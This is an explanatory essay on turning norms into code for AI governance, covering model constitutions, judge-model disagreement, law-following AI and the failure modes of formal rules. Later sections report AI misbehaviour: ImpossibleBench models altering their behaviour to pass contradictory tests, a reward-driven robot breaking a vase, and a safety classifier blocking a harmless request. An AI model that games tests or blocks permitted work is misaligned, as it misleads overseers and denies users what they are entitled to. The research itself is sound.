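Code translated from a written rule can run and look right but still misstate the rule, so checking that it runs isn't enough. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) reports asking a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four rules. Three of the translations ran but were wrong. One rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometers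 directly above the station counted as zero kilometers away. Wiles had accepted all three translations and noticed the errors only when he prepared the paper. Because the test covered only four rules and used an old model, it provides little evidence of how often this happens now.

People also need help seeing what a policy allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that computes which requests an access policy permits and describes them in readable form. In the hardest part of their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

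Finding a proof is less often the obstacle than it used to be. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, with a version that Lean can check, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Mathematicians had agreed on what the conjecture stated long before anyone proved it, but there is no agreed statement of "respects the user's autonomy". An AI system could correctly prove that a care robot follows the first version of the fall rule, and the robot would still leave an unconscious person without help.

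### The grounding problem

Checking a formula requires connecting its terms to facts about the world, a task researchers call grounding. A developer can use a database to look up some facts, such as whether an order belongs to a customer. But no database records whether a user is distressed, so the developer has to use a classifier, often another AI model, to judge that from the conversation.

*PL-Guard* (2026) checks a chatbot's replies against a written policy, which a language model first translates into logical rules about facts such as "the request is harmful" and "the response is harmful". The rules can combine these facts exactly, but they don't determine whether a request is harmful, which is most of what the original policy was about.

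Suppose a chatbot must offer a helpline number whenever a user is distressed. In 10,000 conversations, 200 users are distressed. The classifier recognizes 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged as distressed | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 180 | 20 |
| Not distressed | 490 | 9,310 |

If the chatbot offers the number to all 670 flagged users, a program that checks the log will report perfect compliance. But 20 distressed users received no help, and 73% of those offered the number did not need it. A proof that the chatbot always follows the formula would not reduce these errors. Someone also has to decide what counts as distress before the classifier's errors can be measured.

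*PL-Guard* writes its rules in ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. The final answer can then reflect a classifier's uncertainty, instead of treating a 60% probability as a certainty, but this doesn't help when the classifier assigns a high probability to something false.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing facts that are easier to establish. The Lean monitor requires a confirmation of the particular exchange, which the agent can use only once, rather than an assessment of whether the customer is happy with it. In the experiments, however, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and decided from the conversation whether the customer had agreed. Sankar and colleagues examined runs that a judge model had flagged and found that some of these confirmations were wrong. The monitor had still applied its policy correctly, because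 the proof covers what follows from a confirmation, not whether the customer gave one.

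## Should norms stay in plain language for a model to apply?

The main alternative to formalization is to write a norm in ordinary language and have an AI model interpret it, as a judge does when deciding whether a driver went "no faster than is reasonable". Anthropic and OpenAI govern their models mostly this way.

### The constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. The 84-page document is written primarily for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution covers the general-access models but not every specialized one.

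Anthropic's previous constitution for Claude was basically a list of separate principles, according to The Decoder. The new one mostly explains what Claude should weigh and why, but it keeps a few fixed rules, called "hard constraints", such as the ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic defends relying mostly on judgment by arguing that rules can fail to anticipate a situation and by comparing Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment instead of a checklist.

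OpenAI relies more on ranking. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb. They can override the defaults, so a user who asks for a humorous roast should generally get one despite a default policy against abuse. The October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* puts fixed rules at the "root" level and defaults at the "user" and "guideline" levels. A newer version is dated August 18, 2026.

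In both documents, "hard" describes a rule's priority, not its precision. No user can authorize help with building a bomb, but the model still has to decide whether a question about fertilizer chemistry is a request for such help. The hard rules are therefore not machine-checkable in the sense used here.

### How the text shapes training

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe Anthropic's original method, called Constitutional AI:

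1. A model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one principle, picked at random.
3. The first model revises its answer, and the developer repeats the process with other principles.
4. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a random principle. These choices become the reward for further training.

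Azar reports that Anthropic still uses its constitution to generate training data and rank answers. The new model therefore learns partly from how the judge that ranks the answers interprets each principle. If the principle is "minimize harm", the judge may count only physical harm in one case and include hurt feelings in the next, and the new model will learn from both interpretations.

He and colleagues show how much can depend on interpretation. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 relied on the first law to lock them in the elevator for their safety. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it relied on the same law to let them out, reasoning that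 confinement was now doing more harm than good.

### Do judge models agree with each other?

He et al. took 56 rules from Anthropic's older constitution and asked five open-weight models whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that answers should show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85%.

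These figures do not apply directly to current systems. The judges were fairly small models, and they were given each principle without the explanations in the new constitution. Requiring all five judges to agree is also a demanding test.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used stronger models and a full specification. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by 50%.

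Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. Of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed substantially in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole document and voted on each answer, and an answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios:

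| Scenarios | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When answers vary widely, all five fail more often. Zhang and colleagues suspect the specification, because one of five very different answers should usually be acceptable if the rules allow any acceptable answer. A single failure would be weaker evidence, since it is unsurprising when answers vary that much. In some cases they found that the specification's principles conflicted. Refusing a risky request broke the rule to "assume best intentions", while answering it broke a safety rule. Other scenarios may have been hard for the models.

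The judges also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, with a range of 67.5% to 76.8%. Two judges who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree on 52%. Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, which means that the judges' agreement was about 42% of the way from chance to perfect.

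Most of these disagreements came from different readings of the specification, not from oversights. For example, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 rated this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. A more capable judge would not necessarily resolve this, because the disagreement is over whether "factual" covers omissions.

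The failure rate also depends on how the developer combines the judges' votes. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if a single judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. The developer has to choose a voting rule, much as the Census Bureau had to choose an epsilon.

Both studies measure whether models agree with each other, not whether they agree with people. In the MASK honesty test, human labels usually matched the automated results, but identifying which answer a reply gives is easier than judging whether it respects someone's privacy. People also disagree with each other, as the annotators of confidentiality agreements did, so their judgments are an imperfect standard too.

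### Remedies from statutory interpretation

Courts have had the same problem for centuries and limit it by following precedent, ranking some laws above others, and using interpretive rules called canons. Legislatures and agencies can also rewrite a law that causes confusion. He and colleagues tested versions of two of these remedies, interpretive canons and rewriting.

First, they told the five judges how to read a rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal methods, including a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations that included the original 1,000. Judges without any instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. But no single instruction worked best for every rule, and only a few reduced disagreement about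 the rule on humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One judge model applied each rule in 12 different ways, and a second model looked for wording that made the 12 verdicts agree. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. With the rules shortened here, some of the results were:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
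|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the revised torture rule requires less. If a user asks for a soup recipe, a literal reader could say the answer fails the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, while almost any recipe passes the revised rule. Some of the new agreement probably comes from making the rule easier to satisfy in unrelated conversations.

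He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. For example, judges would always agree on whether an answer followed a rule requiring it to contain a vowel, even if the rule's author wanted something else.

### Using the law itself as the target

A company that writes its own AI constitution chooses the values in it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents instead obey existing law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, explains that agents would bear legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

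Earlier scholars often assumed that someone would have to translate the law into code first. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and search for relevant cases. They give three main reasons for using law:

- Obedience to the user is not enough, because a user with criminal plans would get what they call an "AI henchman".
- The law has more legitimacy than values chosen by a company's employees. They point to early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew "1943 German soldiers" as racially diverse and critics accused the company of building in its own politics.
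- People largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Ethics has no such procedure.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe a broader field with three approaches. Developers can train systems to comply with legal rules, to interpret instructions as lawyers do, or to follow structures borrowed from law. To illustrate the second approach, they imagine a user asking a model to unmask anonymous social media accounts when its only instruction on the matter is to "respect privacy". The model would consider similar past cases and the instruction's purpose. The third approach could borrow from agency law, which sometimes requires an agent to ask the principal what an instruction means before acting on it.

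### Objections to following the law

Plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and some laws against false statements allow statements that are misleading but literally true. Kolt and colleagues accept this and treat the law as a lower bound that other methods must supplement. Some laws also fit AI systems poorly because they depend on what a person knew or intended.

The law differs from place to place. Suppose a Texan uses a Californian company's AI agent, running on servers in Ireland, to collect information about someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the user, the company, the servers and the affected person as possible grounds for choosing a jurisdiction. The agent could follow the strictest law if the others merely permitted what it forbade, but not if one country required a disclosure that another prohibited.

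A law can also be unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggest international human rights as a possible guide. They also warn that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. Unjust laws are a serious problem for the argument from legitimacy, because someone at the company would have to decide which laws are too unjust to obey, and the proposal was meant to reduce the company's role in such choices.

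Strict obedience can be harmful even when the law is good. An autonomous car that always obeyed the speed limit would do so even in a medical emergency, when most people, including many lawmakers, would accept speeding. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise don't expect perfect compliance with every law, but they leave open how much disobedience to allow.

Finally, courts usually decide what a law means after someone has acted, but an agent has to decide before it acts. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore illegitimate influences on the ruling, such as the chance of bribing a judge. Its prediction would also be of limited use for questions that courts rarely reach. The census lawsuits, for example, produced no ruling on differential privacy, so an agent at the Census Bureau would have had no direct precedent to follow.

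For AI agents used by the government, a further question is whose interpretation of the law they should follow. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that office reads discrimination law more narrowly than the courts have, an agent that screens job applicants for a federal agency has to follow one reading or the other. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could even require agents to reject the president's interpretation.

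Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent. Victims may not detect what an agent did or be able to prove that it caused their loss, and legal immunity often protects the government. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents to pass tests of law-following before the government deploys them. This approach relies heavily on the tests, and the results above suggest that judge models may not agree on which agents pass.

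### How plain language compares with formal conditions

Plain-language norms work better in new cases. The rule on pneumatic tires is meant to protect road surfaces, and a model can use that purpose to apply the rule to Lawrence Burr's iron-wheeled chicken coop, even if nobody mentioned chicken coops. The model's answer may be wrong, but a program that only checks a list of vehicles would exempt the coop because it isn't listed.

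Formal conditions are more predictable than plain-language rules. A program returns the same verdict every time it is given the same facts, and people can work out that verdict in advance. The verdict under a plain-language rule may depend on which model judges the case. Predictability matters most to those who have to plan around the rule, such as a company deciding whether it may publish a dataset.

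A formula is also harder to argue with. When a model interprets a norm written in plain language, a user can try to change its interpretation with a false story or a clever argument. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent might itself rationalize instead of reading the law in good faith. The Lean monitor described earlier doesn't consider arguments, but an attacker can still try to mislead whatever supplies its facts.

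The difference is greatest in what a developer can prove. A proof can show that a monitor never allows a payment above a fixed limit, whatever the user writes. For a rule that a model interprets, a developer can usually only report test results. If a model passes 3,000 independent random tests without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident that its violation rate on similar cases is below about 0.1%. This bound assumes that the judge recognized every violation, and it provides little evidence about attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

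### Formal limits around judgment

A developer can combine the two approaches by giving the model broad discretion within a few formal limits. Kolt and colleagues mention similar combinations, in which a learned model interprets legal text and a structured program checks whether an action complies.

Suppose an agent buys household supplies for a family. The rules could be divided like this:

| Decision | Who or what decides |
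|---|---|
| Has the agent spent more than $200 this week? | A program |
| Is the payment going to an approved shop? | A program |
| Is this detergent a fair substitute for the usual one? | The model |
| Is the seller's description misleading? | The model |
| Should the agent buy something that costs more than the weekly limit? | The family |

The program cannot check whether a purchase is a good one, but it limits the damage if the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it. As long as every payment goes through the program, the family can lose at most $200 a week. The limit has to apply to the weekly total, because a $200 limit on each purchase would still allow 50 purchases of $200, which add up to $10,000.

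This division works best when the relevant facts are already in a database, a mistake would do serious harm, and legitimate exceptions are rare. A payment limit meets all three conditions. A ban on helping with biological weapons meets only the last two, because no database records whether a question about microbes is dangerous. A developer can add a classifier to enforce such a ban, but the classifier must also judge which requests are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier protecting Claude 4 Opus had blocked a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology.

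A developer could also have several judge models check an action and ask a person when they disagree. A program can count the votes, even though it cannot interpret the rule. The amount of human review depends on how often the judges disagree. The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study could only pass or flag each answer in this comparison, so their pairwise agreement rates imply that they were unanimous on about 58% of the answers. A person would have had to review the other 42%. That share should be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote their scenarios to be difficult. Even when the judges agree, they could all be misreading a rule in the same way.

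## Why do formal versions of a norm fail?

Suppose a family limits its shopping agent to $200 a week. When the kitchen floods, the agent tries to order a $250 pump, and the program that enforces the limit blocks the payment, although the family would have wanted an exception. The formal version of a norm can fail like this even when the code has no errors. A better formula can prevent some of these failures, but others recur no matter how carefully someone writes it.

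### Cases nobody foresaw

The best-known example in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, which H. L. A. Hart used in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller. The rule clearly covers cars, but people could disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which a judge has to decide on grounds other than the word's meaning.

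Fuller replied with a case from the core, in which local patriots want to put a fully working World War II truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but according to an article quoted by Decision Science News, the rule might still not apply because the memorial poses no risk comparable to that of ordinary traffic. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy.

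If Hart is right, a programmer can formalize the core and refer everything else to a person, but on Fuller's view the program must also recognize the odd cases inside the core. A program with a list of vehicles would classify the memorial as a truck and ban it without referring it to anyone.

Formal rules are still useful. Trucks on pedestals are rare, and a park that needed a ruling on every delivery van would lose most of the benefit of having a rule. The drafter can add an exception for vehicles that nobody will drive, but the rule will need another when an ambulance comes to collect an injured jogger. A park keeper with the power to make exceptions can handle cases that nobody has listed, as long as the keeper is there when they happen.

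### Disagreement about the concept itself

The appeal court could settle whether Lawrence Burr's chicken coop was a vehicle, but arguments about what privacy is tend to continue whatever a court decides. In *Privacy is an Essentially Contested Concept* (2016), Deirdre Mulligan, Colin Koopman and Nick Doty explain why, using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 term for concepts, such as art and democracy, whose proper use reasonable people keep disputing. They compare accounts of privacy along 14 dimensions, including what privacy protects and from whom. They consider the disagreement useful because it helps people adapt the concept to new technology.

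*Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) gives an example in which people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether someone's privacy was violated. Suppose someone uses published census statistics to infer a woman's race from her surname, and the inference is accurate. Advocates of differential privacy would say this does not violate her privacy, because the link between surnames and race is public knowledge. Others would say it does, because it reveals something sensitive about her.

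One reply is that the law has to choose some definition, and an exact one is better than a word that every official reads differently. Taking the strictest reading avoids the choice for FERPA, but not for fairness, because the definitions of fairness conflict. People whose preferred definition is rejected then have good reason to ask for a review of the decision.

### Different programs from the same rule

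A speed limit seems to avoid both problems, since it is about as close to a pure rule as the law gets. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this by asking 52 programmers to write software that issues mock speeding tickets. They gave the programmers an hour of speed data from a commuter's car and a list of the speed limits along the route.

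The programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Others also received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

For the same trip, some of the programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit (Uehiro Centre, *Strict-ish liability?*). Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in one hour.

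The programs differed because a speed limit doesn't specify what counts as one offense. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed every second, and the driver goes over the limit three times, for 60, 120 and 20 seconds. She is more than 5 mph over only during the 120-second stretch, and never more than 10 mph over.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 200 |
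| One for each continuous stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 mph over | 0 |

Police officers had been making these choices without writing them down. Most tolerate speeds 5 to 10 mph over the limit, and an officer with a speed gun usually measures a car once. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the speed limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to that speed, which is a reason for some tolerance.

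The written specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. When the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exception for herself (Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)).

Those programmers had no legal training, so adding a lawyer to the team might help. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law*, using part of the US bankruptcy code. They asked 15 teams to build a tool that shows people which of their debts bankruptcy can cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

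The extract covered debts from fraud, family support and student loans. Courts agree that each type of debt must be considered separately, so this part left no room for interpretation. Only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly, one from each kind of team. Several teams thought people could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling in school. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

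The extract also contained a standard, which lets bankruptcy cancel a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Courts use two different tests for undue hardship, but none of the teams without a law student recognized the phrase as ambiguous. Six of those teams asked users whether they met the standard, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left it out.

All the law students saw the problem, but five of the six mixed teams made the standard stricter so that a program could apply it. The sixth told users to ask a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have canceled the loans of people who were not poor.

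The participants were mostly students, they had at most five hours, and the study took place in 2021, before programmers had today's AI tools. Professional teams would probably make fewer mistakes. But the teams did not notice their errors, which suggests that adding a lawyer does not help much unless the lawyer can follow the code. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the program worked and wrote instructions in a form close to code.

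Lawyers may also miss errors when they review finished code. Merigoux and colleagues gave lawyers a two-hour course in Catala and then showed them code with a deliberate bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code matched the law. Two of them found the bug, and the other five were ready to certify code that was wrong. Merigoux and colleagues consider this result very encouraging after so little training.

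### A correct definition of too narrow a thing

A definition can also work as promised and still leave out what people care about. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a release reveals, but it is designed to let researchers learn about groups.

Kasy argues in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* that differential privacy can leave people worse off. He imagines job seekers, some of whom will later have to care for children or older relatives. Employers want to avoid hiring these people, so applicants have a reason to keep their plans to themselves. If a company collects the information with differential privacy, applicants take no risk by answering, so they all answer. The company then learns which public facts predict caring duties, and employers can use those facts to reject applicants.

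Suppose 10,000 people answer, including 2,000 who recently moved near a school. Of those 2,000, 70% expect to have caring duties, compared with 20% of the others. One person's answer changes the 70% by at most 0.05 percentage points, and noise at an epsilon of 0.5 changes it by about 0.1 points on average. So employers can still learn to avoid people who move near schools, including people who never answered.

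Kasy compares data sharing to carbon emissions, where each person's emissions have almost no effect on that person but the total can be catastrophic. In his view, differential privacy can work like a subsidy for emissions, because it removes people's reason to withhold their data. He would prefer that the people affected decide together which data to collect and how to use it, for example through a randomly selected citizens' council.

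Kasy's argument depends on what people would do without differential privacy. If they would share their data anyway, removing the protection would expose them as individuals, and employers would still learn the pattern. Doctors learn that smoking causes cancer in the same way. So his example is a good reason to restrict what employers may do with predictions, but a weaker reason to avoid differential privacy.

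Publishing a group result can also harm everyone who contributed to it. Clark, Garfinkel and claffy, in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, imagine 100 firms that each report what share of their computers have the latest security update. A trusted organization publishes the average with an epsilon of 1. If no firm has updated anything, the true average is zero, and a reader can infer that it is probably below 3%, so no firm could plausibly claim to have done well. Firms that expect this may refuse to take part.

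Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, are more concerned that differential privacy draws attention away from whether an organization should have collected the data and who should control it. The definition doesn't address these questions because it applies when the organization releases results. They also argue that it can weaken consent, because people have to decide whether to share their data based on a privacy parameter, epsilon, that most of them find hard to interpret.

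In the paper's main example, patients join a hospital study after hearing that it will not reveal sensitive information about their disease. An insurer combines the published results with data on people's spending, identifies people with the disease and raises their premiums. The patients feel that someone has broken a promise, but the company that ran the system replies that it worked as intended and that the insurer could have made similar inferences without the study.

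Defenders reply that differential privacy was never meant to prevent such harms, and Seeman and Susser accept that this is reasonable. Cummings and Sarathy report that some experts go further and deny that inferences about a population can violate privacy at all. Others say such inferences can be a serious risk, and that differential privacy helps by separating this risk from the risk to individuals.

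This defends the definition, but not a company or regulator that treats it as a complete answer. Seeman (2023), in *Framing Effects in the Operationalization of Differential Privacy Systems as Code-Driven Law*, points out that if regulators treated differentially private results as anonymous under the GDPR, companies might no longer have to tell people about some uses of their data. He notes that the researchers who connect differential privacy to the law readily acknowledge its limits, but a company that wants to avoid regulation has less reason to mention them.

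Researchers can extend the mathematics to cover some group harms. Cummings and Sarathy describe "attribute privacy", which can protect a fact about a whole dataset, such as a hospital's mortality rate. But patients choosing a hospital may want to know that rate, so someone still has to decide which facts about groups deserve protection.

### Context that the model leaves out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and four colleagues describe five "traps" for people who model part of a social system and ignore the rest. They wrote about fairness in machine learning, but the same mistakes occur with other norms:

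| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modeling only part of the system that produces the outcome | A tool gives judges fair risk scores, but they follow the scores more often for some defendants than for others |
| Portability | Reusing a solution in a setting it does not fit | A bankruptcy tool uses a definition from disability law |
| Formalism | Replacing a concept that depends on context and argument with a formula | An employer treats a selection ratio as proof of fair hiring |
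| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people will react to the system | Drivers cover their license plates to avoid cameras |
| Solutionism | Building a system where something else would work better | A city installs speed cameras where it needs a speed bump |

A designer can reduce some of these problems by modeling more of the setting. Hartzog and colleagues describe a robotic car that slides through a snowy stop sign and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. A better sensor would fix this, but someone would still have to judge whether an emergency justified speeding to a hospital.

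Automation can change a norm without changing its text, a ripple effect that is harder to plan for. The Cato Institute (2023) describes an experiment in which a city automated the enforcement of its water-use rules. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by about 3%, but the share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14.3%. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators often write laws assuming that enforcement will be expensive and therefore incomplete. If so, a program that catches every violation enforces a stricter rule than legislators intended.

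Sometimes designers depart from a clear rule on purpose. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space over home plate, but the automated system checks only a flat section of it. *Inside Baseball* (2026) treats this as a deliberate gap between a rule and its technological enforcement. Such a gap can be sensible, but fans can argue about it only if they know it exists.

### Optimizing for the letter of a rule

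An imperfect definition becomes more dangerous when a person or an AI system searches for the best way to satisfy it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) explains why by comparing an AI system's objective to a contract. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and there is a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it, because law and custom fill in what a contract leaves out. A robot guided only by its reward will knock the vase over if that is faster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to infer such implied terms.

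In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a system whose objective includes only some of the things people care about, all of which compete for limited resources. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing this objective indefinitely makes people arbitrarily badly off, however well it captures the things it includes.

Suppose a support team has 100 hours a week to divide between answering customers, which its manager measures, and checking the answers, which the manager does not. In this simplified example, the value of the service is the hours spent answering multiplied by the hours spent checking.

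| Hours answering | Hours checking | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A program that maximizes answering time improves the service at first, so the manager may conclude that the measure works. After 50 hours, every further gain on the measure makes the service worse. The theorem does not cover a system that stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they keep updating the objective as they see results.

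In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often AI models violate written instructions in order to pass tests. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so any program that passed had violated the instructions and counted as cheating. On one version of the tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. In some of these cases, it may have taken the tests as a better guide than the instructions to what the user wanted. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks, since programmers use tests to find their mistakes.

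People exploit formal rules too. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of it. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code to take about a third of the fund's money. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) points out that if code is law, such a flaw is a feature, not an error. Most of Ethereum's users did not accept that conclusion and adopted a new version of the blockchain that returned the money.

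### Which failures can better modeling repair?

A practical test is to show the failure to several people who understand the case. If they agree on what should have happened, a drafter can usually write it into the rule. People who know bankruptcy law agree that a tool should consider child support and student loans separately, so the 13 faulty tools needed better programming rather than a new decision.

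When people disagree about what a norm requires, a more detailed model lets whoever writes it decide the question without settling the disagreement. Examples include whether inferring race from a surname violates privacy, which predictions employers may use, and how far over the speed limit a driver may go. A legislature can settle the speeding question for years at a time by choosing a number.

Unforeseen cases also need continuing attention, because people cannot write down their answer to a case nobody has imagined, even if they would agree on it immediately, as they might about the memorial truck. Someone has to be able to make an exception when such a case arises, and to change the rule if similar cases keep appearing.

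Hartzog and colleagues propose keeping human judgment somewhere in any automated system. If cameras detect offenses, a person should review what they flag. If a program also decides who is guilty, a person should review its decisions, and if it issues fines, a person should hear appeals.

Human review can be a weak protection in practice. Hartzog and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust a computer's decision even when they suspect it is malfunctioning. Nobody could carefully review 500 tickets from every commute, so a drafter would first have to decide what counts as one offense to keep the number of cases manageable.

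### Is it useful to force vagueness into the open?

Many researchers think encoding a rule is useful even if nobody uses the program, because it exposes choices that vague wording left open. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied every reading of Italy's current electoral law that an algorithm could follow to the full data from the 2022 general election, and found that the ambiguity led to different outcomes. Parliament can use this result without knowing which reading is correct, by choosing one before the next election, when nobody knows which party the choice will help.

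But writing code does not expose every problem. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) describes mathematical flaws in European traffic regulations and concludes that some could have gone unnoticed even if the law had been written as code. Most of the computer science teams in the bankruptcy study simply copied "undue hardship" into their tools, which left the phrase as vague as before.

Vagueness can also be useful. Legislators who cannot agree on an income limit may agree on "undue hardship", and courts can then adapt the phrase as the cost of living changes. An exact number is easier to attack, as the Census Bureau found after it published its epsilon. But the public can only challenge a choice it can see, so Shay and her colleagues recommended that a standards body set the requirements for automated enforcement and that anyone be able to examine the code.
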